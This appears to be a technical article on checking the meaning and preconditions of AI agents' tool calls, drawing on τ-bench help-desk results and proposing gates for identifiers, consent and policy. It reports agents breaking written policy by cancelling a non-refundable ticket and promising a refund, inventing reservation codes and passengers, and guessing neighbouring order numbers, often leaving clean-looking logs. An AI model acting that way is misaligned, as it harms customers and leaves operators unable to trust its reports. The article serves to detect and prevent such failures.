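# Checking the Meaning and Preconditions of AI Agents' Tool Calls

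## What a correctly formatted tool call can still get wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things like look up a booking, cancel an order or send a payment. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and the software runs that function. Companies use agents for customer service, among other things, where a single call can move a customer's money. A call can follow the required format and still name the wrong booking, pay the wrong sum or break the company's rules. These errors are harder to catch before the function runs than formatting errors, because detecting them requires facts outside the call.

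Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. The software sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with a message to the user or with a tool call. If it is a tool call, the software runs the function and adds the result, such as a record, a confirmation or an error message, to the conversation. Then the model runs again on the longer conversation, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The model never touches the database directly, so another program can always intervene after the model proposes a call and before the software runs it.

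Nearly every such system already checks schema conformance at that moment, meaning that the call fits the tool's schema. The schema declares the tool's fields, the type of each, which ones are required and, for some, the allowed values. The check needs only the call and the schema. It catches a missing date, a word where a number belongs, or a cabin class that the airline does not sell, but passing it does not show that the call is right.

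### One refund with five possible faults

Here is an invented example. A customer writes to an airline about a ticket that cost $192, and the airline's agent emits this call:

`issue_refund(reservation_id="K7Q2MD", amount_cents=192, payment_id="card_4411")`

The schema asks for a reservation code of six capital letters or digits, a positive whole number of cents and a text string for the payment method. The call passes. Any of the following could still be true of it:

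- No lookup in the conversation ever returned the code K7Q2MD. The model produced a string of the right shape, which may match nothing, or may match a stranger's booking.
- The field counts cents. A refund of $192 needs the value 19,200, and this call pays the customer $1.92.
- The flight has already departed, and the airline gives no refunds after departure.
- The customer asked how refunds work and never agreed to one.
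- The customer asked for travel credit. A different function issues credit, so no change to these arguments would make the call right.

These faults are independent, and fixing one can increase the harm from another. If the flight has already left, correcting the refund amount from 192 to 19,200 makes the airline pay a hundred times as much for a refund it does not owe.

A stricter schema would not solve the problem. If the agent makes this call an hour before departure in one conversation and an hour after departure in another, the two calls are identical. Any check that uses only the call will therefore accept both or reject both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

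Real transcripts contain the same kind of error. OpenRouter, a company that routes traffic to many AI models, has a *τ²-Bench* page that scores models on a simulated airline help desk. It includes a run by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in which the customer wanted to remove a passenger named Sophia from a booking. The agent's first call was a write that used a reservation code the customer had never given and a passenger, "John Doe", born on 1 January 1990, who appears nowhere in the data. The call still satisfied the schema. OpenRouter comments that small models can therefore look fine on format-level measures of tool use and still fail the task.

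*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the trouble lies beyond the schema. The study put a rule-checking program between five Qwen models and the tools of simulated retail, airline and telecom help desks, then sorted the 1,702 calls that the program stopped. Of these, 551 did not fit the tool interface, nearly always because a telecom agent tried to operate the customer's own phone. The other two thirds were well-formed. Some clashed with the current state of the records, like a cancellation after departure. Some came before the agent had identified the customer or read the record. Some lacked authority, 338 were writes that the customer had not confirmed, and others were forbidden by the policy. The proportions will not carry over to every system, because the models are small (the largest has 27 billion parameters), a few of the rules were stricter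 than the written policy, and one agent that keeps trying can add many calls to the count. The sorting also has no natural place for two of the refund's faults. Paying $1.92, or paying cash instead of credit, may break no rule in the policy even though the customer was due something else.

### Wrong changes that raise no error

Mistakes usually matter more in write calls than in read calls, which only retrieve information. A write call changes records or the outside world, for example by cancelling a booking, rebooking it or making a payment. A mistaken write can leave someone without a flight, while a mistaken read usually wastes a step, although the agent may go on to rely on the wrong record.

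Whether a mistaken write goes through depends on the tool. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) distinguishes permissive tools from self-enforcing ones. A permissive tool executes any well-formed call. For example, an airline's cancellation function checks that the reservation exists, then marks it as cancelled regardless of the fare class, the time since booking or any flights already flown. The airline's rules on those points exist only in a document that the model is instructed to follow. A self-enforcing tool refuses calls that break the rules. For example, a retail cancellation function returns an error and changes nothing unless the order is still pending and the reason is valid.

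One set of tools can reject some wrong calls and carry out others. The airline function that Llama 3.1 8B called when it tried to remove Sophia rejected the change with an error about the number of passengers, and the agent sent the identical call four more times. The invented `issue_refund` could do either. If K7Q2MD matches no booking, even a function with few checks will probably return an error, but if it matches a stranger's booking, the refund will go through.

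That second outcome is a silent failure, a wrong change to the records that raises no error message. In a case described by OpenRouter, a customer asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The policy forbids cancelling such a ticket. The agent read the reservation, which showed the fare type, purchase time and lack of insurance, but cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. The tool reported no problem, and an operator skimming the log would have seen a polite, finished conversation.

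Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the same model's failures on the airline tasks ended with a wrong database and no tool error. That figure may overstate silent failures in the strict sense, since it would also include runs in which the agent left out a necessary change. Still, a system that waits for error messages will miss most of what goes wrong. Reading the transcript afterwards is not a dependable substitute. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that a language-model judge passed at least ten of 11 runs that contained a forbidden write. Current models have the same problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 5, on 507 business workflows and reports that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid calls that changed the records.

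### The τ-bench family of tests

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from one family of benchmarks. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched the first, τ-bench, in June 2024. Each task gives the agent a database, a set of tools and a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day or, if that isn't possible, to cancel and rebook. The policy forbids changing basic economy tickets, or cancelling them more than 24 hours after purchase. The customer's basic economy ticket is less than a day old, so the agent must refuse the change but may cancel, though the same cancellation would break the policy a few hours later.

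*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retail and airline domains and adds telecom support, in which the customer has tools too. The simulated customer can toggle airplane mode or restart the phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through these steps. A program assembled 2,285 telecom tasks from small building blocks, each with a fault to plant, a fix and a test that the fix worked. The researchers sampled 114 of these tasks for regular use. The bottom row of the table comes from *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which sorts the tasks by whether the agent should make a change or prevent a forbidden one. Its retail set has 114 tasks, one fewer than the original.

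| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans |
| Agent's tools | 6 read, 7 write | 6 read, 6 write | 7 read, 6 write |
| Customer's tools | none | none | 15 read, 15 write |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 | 114 |
| Tasks that call for a refusal | 7 of 114 | 24 of 50 | 43 of 114 |

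To score OpenRouter's airline runs, the checker replays the reference solution's calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed to hear, such as a total. A run must pass both tests to get any credit. In telecom, Barres and colleagues instead test conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Checking the final state catches silent failures because the benchmark has a known right answer to compare with, which a live service lacks.

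The method also passes any agent that changes nothing when the right outcome is a refusal, even if the agent was rude or never looked at the booking. Nearly half of the airline tasks are of this type, so an agent that refused every request might score near 48%. GPT-4o mini scored 29.6% in the runs by Reddy and colleagues, so it would probably have done better by never acting.

The answer keys have had errors too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known grading or specification problems, such as wrong answers or contradictions in the policy, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The next version fixed many of these. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement credits outside audits, notably one by Amazon, for many of the corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks; Barres dates that release to 18 March 2026. Airline results from before the corrections are somewhat suspect,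 particularly when a study's findings depend on a few tasks.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

GPT-4o mini cancelled the basic economy ticket in one run and correctly refused in another. An average success rate hides this, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

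C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. With 3 successes in 5 trials, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two of the trials, and in C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs both succeeded, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

Squaring the success rate would be simpler and would give 0.36, but this method gives too high a value on average, because noise in the estimated rate raises the expected value of its square. The counting formula has no such bias. If the true chance of success is p, each group of k trials has probability p^k of all succeeding, so the average over groups has expected value p^k.

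In the runs by Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini solved 29.6% of tasks on a single attempt but only 8.0%, or 4 of 50, on all five attempts (pass^5). If every task had carried the same 29.6% chance, pass^5 would have been about 0.2%, so the agent was reliable on a few tasks and inconsistent on many others. Newer models score higher but also drop when they must succeed repeatedly. Guy reports that Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% on one attempt to 47.5% at pass^20, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. The gap between the two models is nine points on single attempts and thirty at pass^20, and the larger gap is closer to what matters for a company that will receive the same request from thousands of customers.

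### Scores in late 2026

GPT-5.1 leads the airline tasks in OpenRouter's snapshot of 3 December 2026, with 80.0% from a run on 20 November. The order at the top means little, because the first 39 entries are within five points of each other and repeated runs of most of them vary by one to three points. Bad tool calls also don't cause all the failures. The simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation early, and the checker can fail an agent for writing "$23,552.50" when the required string is "23553".

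Top scores on telecom are close to the maximum, but results vary widely between studies. The *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, listed its top three models at 98.8% to 99.1% in late November 2026. Kang and colleagues measured 38.4% for GPT-5.4 on telecom without any added checks, and 19.3% at pass^4. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, an open-source reimplementation of the benchmark, reports 93.9% for the older GPT-5. GPT-4.1 played the simulated customer in both, so that choice does not explain the gap. Stricter scoring or different model settings might. The safe comparison is between the same agent with and without a check in a single study.

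Kang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scores 80.0% on retail tasks in one attempt and 59.6% at pass^4. Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80% in all three older domains, but the best model it lists scores 37.4% in the banking domain introduced with τ³-bench, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Search is only part of the difficulty. At launch the top score was about 25%, and success rose only to about 40% when Sierra gave the agent exactly the documents it needed.

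## Deciding what information a check must see

In the invented example, a check that receives only the refund call cannot determine whether the flight has left, however it processes the call. A builder therefore has to decide what information each check receives before deciding how the check should use it.

### Sorting errors by the evidence that exposes them

It is more useful to sort the errors that a schema check misses by the evidence needed to detect them than to group them all as semantic errors, as *Gecko* (2026) does. That group is too broad to guide a design, because a call that involves a departed flight needs a different check from one that lacks consent.

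| Evidence | Errors it can expose | Faults in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The call alone | Six passengers on a booking that allows five | None |
| Current records | A change to an order that has already shipped | The flight has departed; the refund is $1.92 instead of $192 |
| Earlier calls | A write before any identity check | No lookup returned the code K7Q2MD |
| The conversation | A booking without the customer's approval | The customer never agreed to a refund |
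| The user's intent | A correct procedure for the wrong goal | The customer wanted travel credit |

Checking the code and the amount can require more information than the table shows. If K7Q2MD matches no booking, looking it up in the records is enough to catch the error. If it matches another customer's booking, the check also needs the identity of the customer the agent is serving, which comes from earlier calls. The amount is wrong if the airline owes the full fare but could be right for a partial refund, so the check needs the refund rule as well as the fare.

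Intent has its own row because what a customer wants can differ from what they wrote. The transcript records whether the customer said yes, but a customer who writes "refund" may mean travel credit. A check can only infer the customer's intent from the conversation, but the agent can ask.

A check may need to see earlier calls, even if each was acceptable on its own. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes business workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy, for example when a cumulative sum exceeds a limit. Suppose an airline requires a manager's approval for compensation above $500 per customer. Three $200 certificates for the same customer would each pass a check that sees only one call at a time, although they total $600.

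How often each kind of error occurs depends on the setting. Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, took 88 functions from three business applications, such as a support-ticket system. They generated test inputs for each function, had a language model rewrite the inputs as plain-language requests, and compared the agent's calls with the original inputs. These are the results for the 629 requests that reflected their inputs most accurately:

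| Error | Mistral-Large | Llama 3.1 405B | Evidence that usually exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 20% | 45% | The call and its schema |
| Missing parameter | 9% | 19% | The call and its schema |
| Invented parameter name | 1% | 8% | The call and its schema |
| Wrong value | 18% | 44% | The user's request |
| Wrong tool | 3% | 1% | The user's request |
| No error | 53% | 35% | |

One request can contain several errors. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The wrong values also include harmless changes, such as "John Doe" for "john doe". Some of these errors have a simpler remedy than a check. On 134 requests to the ticket system, adding an example input to each tool's description cut Mistral-Large's rate of wrong values from 33% to 7%.

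Each test was a single request with no company policy to follow, so errors involving consent or a skipped step had little chance to appear. Such errors were common in the simulated help desks that Sankar and colleagues studied. Of the 1,702 calls that their program stopped, 411 skipped a required earlier step, although 164 of those broke only the two rules that are stricter than the written policy. In 268 calls, the request concerned something the customer did not own. These categories overlap.

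### The price of leaving out the history

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents PolicyGuard, a critic that reads the whole conversation before each write call. An appendix quantifies what a check loses if it receives only the call.

Let A be the proposed call and H the history, meaning the conversation and the earlier tool calls with their results. Let Y be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let p = P(Y = 1 | H, A) be the probability that it complies, given the history and the call. A check that receives only the call outputs a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and its error is (Y − g(A))². The lowest average error that any such check can reach is

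min E[(Y − g(A))²] = E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

A check that uses the full history perfectly still has an error of E[p(1 − p)], because the history leaves some uncertainty about compliance. Not seeing the history adds an error of E[Var(p | A)], which measures how much the probability of compliance varies among histories that lead to the same call.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a history and a call. Y then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The expected squared distance between a random variable and a fixed number is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean to that number, so

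E[(Y − g(A))² | H, A] = p(1 − p) + (p − g(A))²

The check doesn't affect p(1 − p). Over the histories that lead to the call A, the average of (p − g(A))² is smallest when g(A) equals the mean of p, and this minimum is Var(p | A). Averaging over all calls gives the formula.

Suppose an agent makes the same refund call in many conversations, the customer has clearly agreed in 70% of them, and whether the call is correct depends only on that consent. Given the conversation, the probability p that the call is correct is 1 if the customer agreed and 0 otherwise, so p(1 − p) is always 0 and a check that reads the conversation can be right every time. A check that can't see the conversation does best by scoring every call 0.7, which gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

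A gate must either allow or block each call, and it must treat identical calls the same way. If 300 of 1,000 identical refund calls lack consent, the gate either allows those 300 or blocks the 700 legitimate ones. Blocking half of the calls at random would allow about 150 refunds without consent and block about 350 legitimate ones. Blocking all the calls is better than allowing them all only if a refund without consent is more than 7/3 times as harmful as a false block.

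The result is a standard decomposition. The same proof covers a check that also reads the records, if H includes the records and A is replaced with everything the check receives. Extra evidence can lower the minimum error but never raise it, and a stronger model cannot make up for missing evidence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a check with the full history will reach the minimum, since a critic can misread a conversation.

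### How much of an airline policy depends on the history

To see how often this matters, Kang and colleagues split the 167-line airline policy of τ²-bench into 43 separate requirements. They found that a check can decide 14 of them from the call's arguments, with arithmetic or a fixed table where necessary. The other 29, or 67%, depend on the conversation, on the result of an earlier read call, or on both. Their labels for the individual rules give this breakdown:

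| Part of the policy | Call alone | Earlier reads | Conversation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Booking | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Changes | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 15 | 4 |

The count of 29 is uncertain. Kang and colleagues name three borderline rules that would reduce it to 26, but other labels seem too generous, and correcting them would raise it. For example, the audit treats the rule that a changed booking must keep its origin and destination as decidable from the call, but a check surely needs the old booking to apply it. Either way, a check that receives only the arguments cannot enforce most of the policy.

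A check that can read the database could also decide the ten requirements in the "earlier reads" column, which concern facts stored there, such as the fare type or whether a flight has already flown. That would bring the decidable requirements to 24 of 43. The remaining 19 involve the conversation, and some of them, like the ban on subjective recommendations, concern the agent's messages and may never come up in a tool call.

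Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged that code can enforce 42 of the 51 requirements they took from τ²-bench, a more optimistic figure than the other audit's. The two audits count requirements differently, but much of the gap probably comes from what Hong and colleagues allow the code to do. Their checks can read the records, send fixed messages and run their own confirmation step. Builders can sometimes use such steps to give a simple check the evidence it needs. For example, a confirmation button records consent as an event, which a gate can test without having to interpret a chat message.

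This doesn't always work well. The airline's agent is allowed to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues mention a cruder rule that code could enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule would deny compensation to many customers with valid claims, because they would never type that.

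Kang and colleagues also tested what happens when a critic can't see the conversation. They used GPT-5.4 as both agent and critic on the 26 airline tasks that require a change, with four runs of each. The critic always received the policy and the earlier tool calls with their results. The agent succeeded in 26% of the 104 runs when the critic also received the conversation, and in none when it did not. Removing the conversation slightly raised success on the tasks that call for a refusal, from 95.8% to 99.0%.

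This is what the theorem predicts for a check that can't tell legitimate calls from violations and blocks them all. The critic probably failed in this direction because its instructions told it to treat any step without evidence as missing. A critic told to allow doubtful calls might have let the violations through instead. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang and colleagues report that the same agent succeeds in 43% of such runs with no critic, so even the critic that read everything, including the conversation, did net harm on these tasks.

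### Inside the tool or in front of it

A builder can put a check inside the tool or in the software that passes calls from the model to the tool. A check inside the tool can read the records directly and applies to every caller, including other agents and human staff. It can also test a condition and make the change in one database transaction, so the record cannot change between the two steps. The tool is usually the better place for rules about the records. Hong and colleagues criticise benchmarks for using permissive tools that leave the model to enforce even basic rules of this kind.

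But a tool doesn't normally receive the conversation, and a builder often can't modify a tool that belongs to another company. A check in front of the tool avoids both problems, but some calls may bypass it, and the records may change after it reads them. Sankar and colleagues therefore guarantee compliance only if every consequential call passes through their program and its view of the records is accurate. Their program also ties each customer confirmation to one exact proposal and one version of the records, and accepts each confirmation only once.

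Where a check runs doesn't determine what information it receives. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that runs generated code just before each write call. By design, that code can use the call's arguments, the chat history and read-only tools. Yet the PolicyGuard study lists ToolGuard as a system that uses only arguments, on the grounds that its generated guards receive no chat history. The same study estimates that those guards make roughly seven to ten hidden read calls in each run that requires a change, so "only arguments" is not quite accurate. An auditor should look at the inputs the running code uses, since the design document and a rival's comparison table can both be misleading.

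Even a program that receives the conversation may make little use of it. Kang and colleagues give the example of PCAS, a rule-based monitor whose published airline policy searches the messages for keywords. Such a search could miss a customer's agreement if the customer words it unexpectedly.

### What a check on write calls misses

ToolGuard and PolicyGuard both check only the six airline tools that change records. This is sensible because read calls don't change records and each judgement by a critic requires an extra model call, but it leaves several gaps.

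An agent can promise a refund in a message and never call the refund function. The records don't change and no check runs, but the customer reasonably expects the money. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard doesn't cover such promises. Zwerdling and colleagues point out a related gap in ToolGuard, which has no call to inspect when an agent refuses a cancellation that the customer is entitled to under the policy. Read calls can also cause harm, since an agent can open a stranger's booking and repeat its contents to the customer.

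The agent can also go wrong long before it proposes a write. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang and colleagues prove that checking only certain calls preserves the required procedure if and only if every possible first departure from it happens at one of those calls. Telecom support often doesn't meet this condition, because the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, and it may do all of this without a single write call. About 54% of the telecom policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

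PolicyGuide therefore has a critic review the conversation after each customer message and tell the agent the next step. On the telecom tasks, this raised pass^4 from 19.3% to 61.4%, while PolicyGuard, which checks write calls, reached only 20.2%. Checking earlier explains little of that gain by itself. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% with no critic, 32.5% with PolicyGuard and 35.0% with a critic that read the plain policy text at every customer message. It rose to 67.5% when that critic also had a map of the required steps, compiled from the policy in advance.

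## Checking identifiers and invented arguments

In the refund example, the model made up the reservation code K7Q2MD. A program can detect this kind of error without interpreting any policy, by searching the conversation for the code and looking it up in the database.

### Why models invent values

Missing information is probably the most common cause of invented arguments. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests that called for a tool, some of which had details added, removed or converted. Removing a detail reduced accuracy the most, because the models tended to fill the gap instead of withholding the call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, repeats an earlier study's explanation that training teaches a model to produce plausible next words, and that a made-up code can be as plausible as a real one.

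Required fields make invented arguments more likely. The blog post *The Hallucinated Tool Argument That Passed Schema Validation* (tianpan.co) explains that providers can now enforce the schema while the model is writing, by ruling out any next piece of text that would break it. With this enforcement, a model that has begun a refund call has to put six characters in the reservation field, even if the customer gave no code.

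Sometimes the user gives a name but the tool needs an identifier. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a user asking a factory agent about defects at "the bonding station". The station's identifier was S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1". The search returned nothing, so the agent reported no defects, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) lists poor tool documentation and irregular tool results as other causes of such errors.

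Models also miscopy values they already have. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, looked at ten wrong arguments that a checking model had endorsed. Eight were close to the correct value, such as a long encoded string with one or two characters changed or a date one day off. Near copies are more likely than other errors to get past a checker, so they surely make up a smaller share of all errors.

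An error message can lead an agent to guess another identifier. The blog post gives the example of an agent that tries order ORD-739241, gets a "not found" message, and then tries ORD-739242 and ORD-739243. Each call passes the schema check, and a reviewer could mistake the log for a careful search.

### How often it happens

In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) gave nine open-weight models 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research, and ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 120,801 calls by a coding agent and counted those based on a false assumption about its workspace, such as that a missing file existed. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models tasks that a tool's documented arguments could not accomplish, to see whether the models would invent arguments.

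| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tzanis and Klontzas | Calls with at least one invented value | 5.5–19.7% |
| Tzanis and Klontzas | Requests lacking a required value, where the model invented it | up to 62.1% |
| Chethan | Factory queries with an invented identifier | 43% (31 of 72) |
| Shan and colleagues | Calls that assumed something false about the workspace | 7.9% |
| Alam and colleagues | Tests with a risky undocumented argument | 0.78% |

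Models rarely invent tool names or argument names. In the tests by Tzanis and Klontzas, no model called a tool that did not exist, and only three of the nine used argument names missing from the schema. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, found 34 calls to nonexistent tools when ten hosted models wrote their calls as unconstrained text, but only three through the other interface. Invented argument values are much more common. Most of those that Tzanis and Klontzas found were settings the user had never mentioned, such as file paths and options.

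The highest rates come from fairly small open-weight models, so the leading models probably do better. But the most accurate language-model agent that Tzanis and Klontzas tested still invented the missing value in 27.6% of the incomplete requests, and turning on reasoning did not remove the problem.

Chethan's text attributes 27 empty results to the 31 invented identifiers, but the results table lists those 27 as a separate group, and only the table's version adds up to 72 queries. Either way, most of the failures raised no error.

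### Four checks in order

For a field that names a record, a gate can run these checks before the call:

```
check_record_id(id, session):
    if not has_source(id, session):
        return REFUSE "no message or tool result contains this ID"
    record = database.find(id)
    if record is missing
       or session.customer not in record.people_with_access:
        return REFUSE "this customer has no such record"
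    for each detail the customer gave about the record:
        if record contradicts the detail:
            return ASK "which record does the customer mean?"
    return ALLOW
```

The four checks are provenance, existence, ownership and agreement with the customer's description. The provenance check comes first because it needs only the session's text. The gate gives the same message for a record that does not exist and for one that belongs to someone else, because otherwise the agent might tell a customer that a stranger's booking exists.

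### Provenance

The provenance of a value is where it came from: the user, a tool result or the model's own invention. The simplest test is a text search:

```
has_source(value, session):
    texts = customer messages + successful tool results + account data
    if value appears in texts as a whole word:
        return TRUE
    for each phrase in texts:
        # ignore differences in case, spacing, date and number format
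        if normalise(phrase) == normalise(value):
            return TRUE
    return FALSE
```

The search must leave out error messages and the agent's own messages, because both can contain invented identifiers. For example, the error "Order ORD-739241 not found" contains the invented number, which would then pass on the second attempt. The search should also match whole words. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a test that looks for invented identifiers in an agent's final answer by checking whether each one occurs anywhere in the tool results. A search like that would accept the truncated number ORD-73924, because it is part of ORD-739241.

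Ma and colleagues give the best figures on how well such a search works. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step requests such as renting a car, they compared the correct arguments with wrong ones that 30 models had produced. Their search allowed for differences in case, spacing, and date and number format. Of the 999 wrong values, 747 had no source in the history, so a provenance check would catch 75% of them. But 462 of the 1,639 correct values had no source either, so the check would wrongly block 28% of them. On a second benchmark, of financial queries, 29% of the correct values had no source.

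A false-block rate of 28% is far too high for a rule that covers every argument. If 5% of an agent's values are wrong and the same rates hold, the check would rightly stop 37 of every 1,000 values and wrongly stop 268. Most of the correct values without a source are ones the model had to work out. If a user asks for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon" and the tool requires 24-hour time, the correct value is 17:00, which appears nowhere in the request. A stricter rule would block even more. *CAST* (2026), for example, includes instructions for a judge to accept only values that appear verbatim in its sources and to reject values based on common sense or typical defaults.

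A better design refuses a call because a value has no known source only when the field holds an identifier, which an agent should copy and never work out. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar approach to defend agents against attacks. Its program checks whether a value exactly matches a known one, then whether it is a reliable transformation of one. If the source is still unclear, the program treats the value as untrusted when the argument decides what the call may affect, and otherwise asks a language model. An argument's name is not enough to show whether it decides this, since a field called "query" holds harmless text in a search tool but a command in a tool that edits a database.

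If the user never mentioned an optional setting, the gate can sometimes drop that argument and let the tool use its documented default. Amounts and dates often come from calculations, so they need separate checks.

When a value has no match but may still be right, a builder can ask a second model what the value should be. Ma and colleagues found that this works better if the second model doesn't see the proposed value. In their method, DeRef, one model reads the full history and writes down the expected value and its source, and a judge then compares the proposal with that note. They measured how often the judge scored a random correct value above a random wrong one, where 50% is chance. For values without a source, their largest judge improved from 75% to 93% with the note, while giving it the full history without the note did not help. On this benchmark, the second model endorsed the wrong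 value in 6.6% of cases when it saw the proposal and 1.1% when it did not.

Provenance checks also miss wrong values that come from a valid source. In the same data, 252 of the 999 wrong values appeared somewhere in the history. An agent that looks up a customer's four bookings and cancels the wrong one will pass the check, because all four codes appear in a tool result.

### Existence and the arithmetic of guessing

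The second check looks the identifier up in the authoritative records. How well this catches an invented identifier depends on how many of the possible identifiers are in use. If a model picks at random, the chance of hitting a real record is

p = live records / possible identifiers

| Identifier | Possible values | Live records | Chance that a guess is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six letters or digits | 36^6, about 2.18 billion | 2 million | 0.09% |
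| Seven digits | 10 million | 6 million | 60% |
| Thirteen digits | 10 trillion | 6 million | 0.00006% |

Out of 10,000 invented six-character codes, about nine would match a stranger's booking and the check would catch the rest. With seven-digit numbers, about 6,000 would match a real record and pass. Repeated guesses increase the risk. If each guess has probability p of matching a real record, the chance that at least one of n guesses matches is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After three guesses, this is 0.28% for the six-character codes and 94% for the seven-digit numbers.

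Models don't guess at random, so these figures can be too high or too low. "BOND-1" could not match anything in a factory that numbers its stations S1 to S6. But if a shop numbers its orders in sequence, the number next to a real one is almost certainly real too, even if few of the possible numbers are in use. Long random identifiers avoid this problem, although a company often can't change the numbers already printed on its customers' receipts.

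StateMirror, a program built by Shan and colleagues, works out what a coding agent's proposed command requires, such as a file, a software package or a named function, and looks for each in the workspace without running the command. If it can't determine whether something exists, it lets the command through. On 2,508 commands that human annotators had labelled, it caught 72% of those with a false assumption, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. Language models that judged the same commands from a summary of the workspace took 14 to 18 seconds and were less accurate.

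Most misses occurred because the program did not work out everything a command needed. The false alarms came mainly from files that the command or an earlier step would create, and from text that only looked like a file path. A help desk's gate can raise similar false alarms if it reads a copy of the database that lacks a booking made a minute ago.

The 94% figure would probably be lower in live use, because more than half of the labelled commands were faulty, compared with 7.9% of the calls in the researchers' earlier survey. StateMirror raised an alarm on 5.8% of the commands that contained no false assumption. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary calls would produce about 57 correct alarms and 53 false ones. The number of false alarms may be smaller, because the researchers drew their test commands from suspected failures, where faulty and sound commands are harder to tell apart than in ordinary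 calls.

### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit that a formula computes from the others, so that a program can detect many errors without a lookup. It is most useful when a large share of the possible numbers are in use, because then a miscopied number often belongs to someone else.

The Luhn formula, which payment cards use, can also add a check digit to an order number such as 739241. The formula doubles every second digit from the right, starting with the last, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. This turns 7, 3, 9, 2, 4, 1 into 7, 6, 9, 4, 4, 2, which add up to 32. The check digit brings the total to the next multiple of ten, so it is 8 and the full number is 7392418. If an agent gets a "not found" message and tries 7392419 instead, the number fails the check because its total, 41, is not a multiple of ten.

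| Scheme | One wrong digit | Two neighbouring digits swapped | Random number passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn (payment cards) | Always detects | Detects all except 09 and 90 | 1 in 10 |
| Modulus 11 (older book numbers) | Always detects | Always detects | 1 in 11 |
| Modulus 97 (international bank account numbers) | Always detects | Always detects | 1 in 97 |

The modulus 11 scheme shows why such formulas catch errors. It multiplies each of the ten digits by a different weight from 1 to 10 and requires the sum of the products to be divisible by 11. If a digit with weight w is off by d, the sum changes by w × d. This change is never a multiple of 11, because 11 is prime and both w and d are between 1 and 10 in size. If two different digits a and b with weights w and v trade places, the sum changes by (w − v)(a − b), which is not a multiple of 11 for the same reason. The scheme needs an eleventh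 symbol to represent 10, which is the X at the end of some old book numbers.

Check digits are much weaker against a number that the model made up entirely. If the shop with six million orders adds a Luhn digit to its seven-digit numbers, a random eight-digit guess matches a real order 6% of the time instead of 60%. That is still far worse than the six-character booking code, even without a check digit. A check digit also can't help when the agent correctly copies the number of the wrong order.

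### Ownership

An ownership check verifies that a record belongs to the customer the agent is serving. With this check, the share of possible numbers in use has almost no effect on whether an invented number passes. If a customer has three orders among ten million possible numbers, a random guess matches one of them with a probability of 3 in 10 million.

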